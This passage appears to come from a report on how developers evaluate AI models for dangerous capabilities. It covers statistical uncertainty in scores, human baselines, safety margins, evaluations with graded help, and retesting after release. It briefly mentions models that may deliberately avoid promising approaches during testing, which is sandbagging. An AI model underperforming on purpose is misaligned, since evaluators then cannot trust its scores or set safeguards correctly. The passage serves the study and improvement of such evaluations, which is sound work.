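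Chance also affects the score. With 100 independent tasks, a score of 48 per cent is compatible with a true rate between about 38 and 58 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, so the developer could not rule out a rate below 40 per cent. With 400 tasks, the range narrows to about 43 to 53 per cent. A cautious developer would add the safeguards in either case, because the score gives no good reason to think the rate is below the threshold.

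Finally, the guide might be dangerous without the model. If people with the guide and no model complete 45 per cent of the tasks, the model adds only three points to the success rate, though it might still let them attack far more targets. If they complete 5 per cent, the model adds 43 points. The model's two scores would be the same in both cases, so the developer would also need to test a group of people with the guide alone.

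### Allowing for instructions that the test leaves out

A developer who has only the unaided score can add a safety margin. With a margin of 10 points, the safeguards would apply from 30 per cent, which just catches the model in the example. That margin would miss a model that scores 25 per cent unaided and 43 per cent with the guide. A margin of 20 points would catch both, but also a model that scores 22 per cent unaided and 24 per cent with the guide.

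A margin is easy to apply and offers some protection against instructions that nobody has thought of. However, it leads to unnecessary safeguards or delays for models that instructions would not make dangerous, and it does not protect against help that adds more than the margin allows. No single figure suits every task, since the help in the earlier tests added anything from nothing to 80 points. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its sixfold buffer, and explains that it could not confidently predict with its techniques how large the buffer should be.

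An evaluation with graded help replaces this guess with a measurement. The developer would run the model on the same tasks without help, with a general hint, and with the public guide, and might add a version with an expert's instructions. Ten runs at each of three levels would cost only about $5,000 in computing, based on AISI's median cost of $168 a run for GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardened network. Specialists who can find or write good instructions are likely to cost more, and any new instructions for a harmful task would be dangerous if they leaked.

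Graded help shows only the effect of the instructions that testers supply, not the effect of a guide that somebody writes later or an approach that suits the model better than any human method. A poor guide could also lead testers to wrongly conclude that instructions make no difference. For models that may be avoiding promising approaches, Clymer suggests that a person also propose a strategy and check whether the model carries it out competently. This needs no further training, but the person has to think of the strategy.

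Retesting after release accounts for instructions that did not exist at the time of the first test. Redwood Research recommends repeating evaluations as methods for training and running models improve. This means retesting every model still in use and continually watching for new guides and techniques. Guides that appear between tests are not covered until the next one. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, Risk Reports may be six months apart, and each may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If a guide appears just after that date, about seven months could pass before a report has to cover it, although the company may act sooner.

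The value of retesting also depends on whether the developer still controls the model. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it when a new guide raises its score. Once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer can still warn the public about a higher score but can't withdraw the model. The developer therefore has to do most of the evaluation before release, by fine-tuning the model, testing it with existing public instructions, and leaving a larger safety margin for instructions that don't exist yet.
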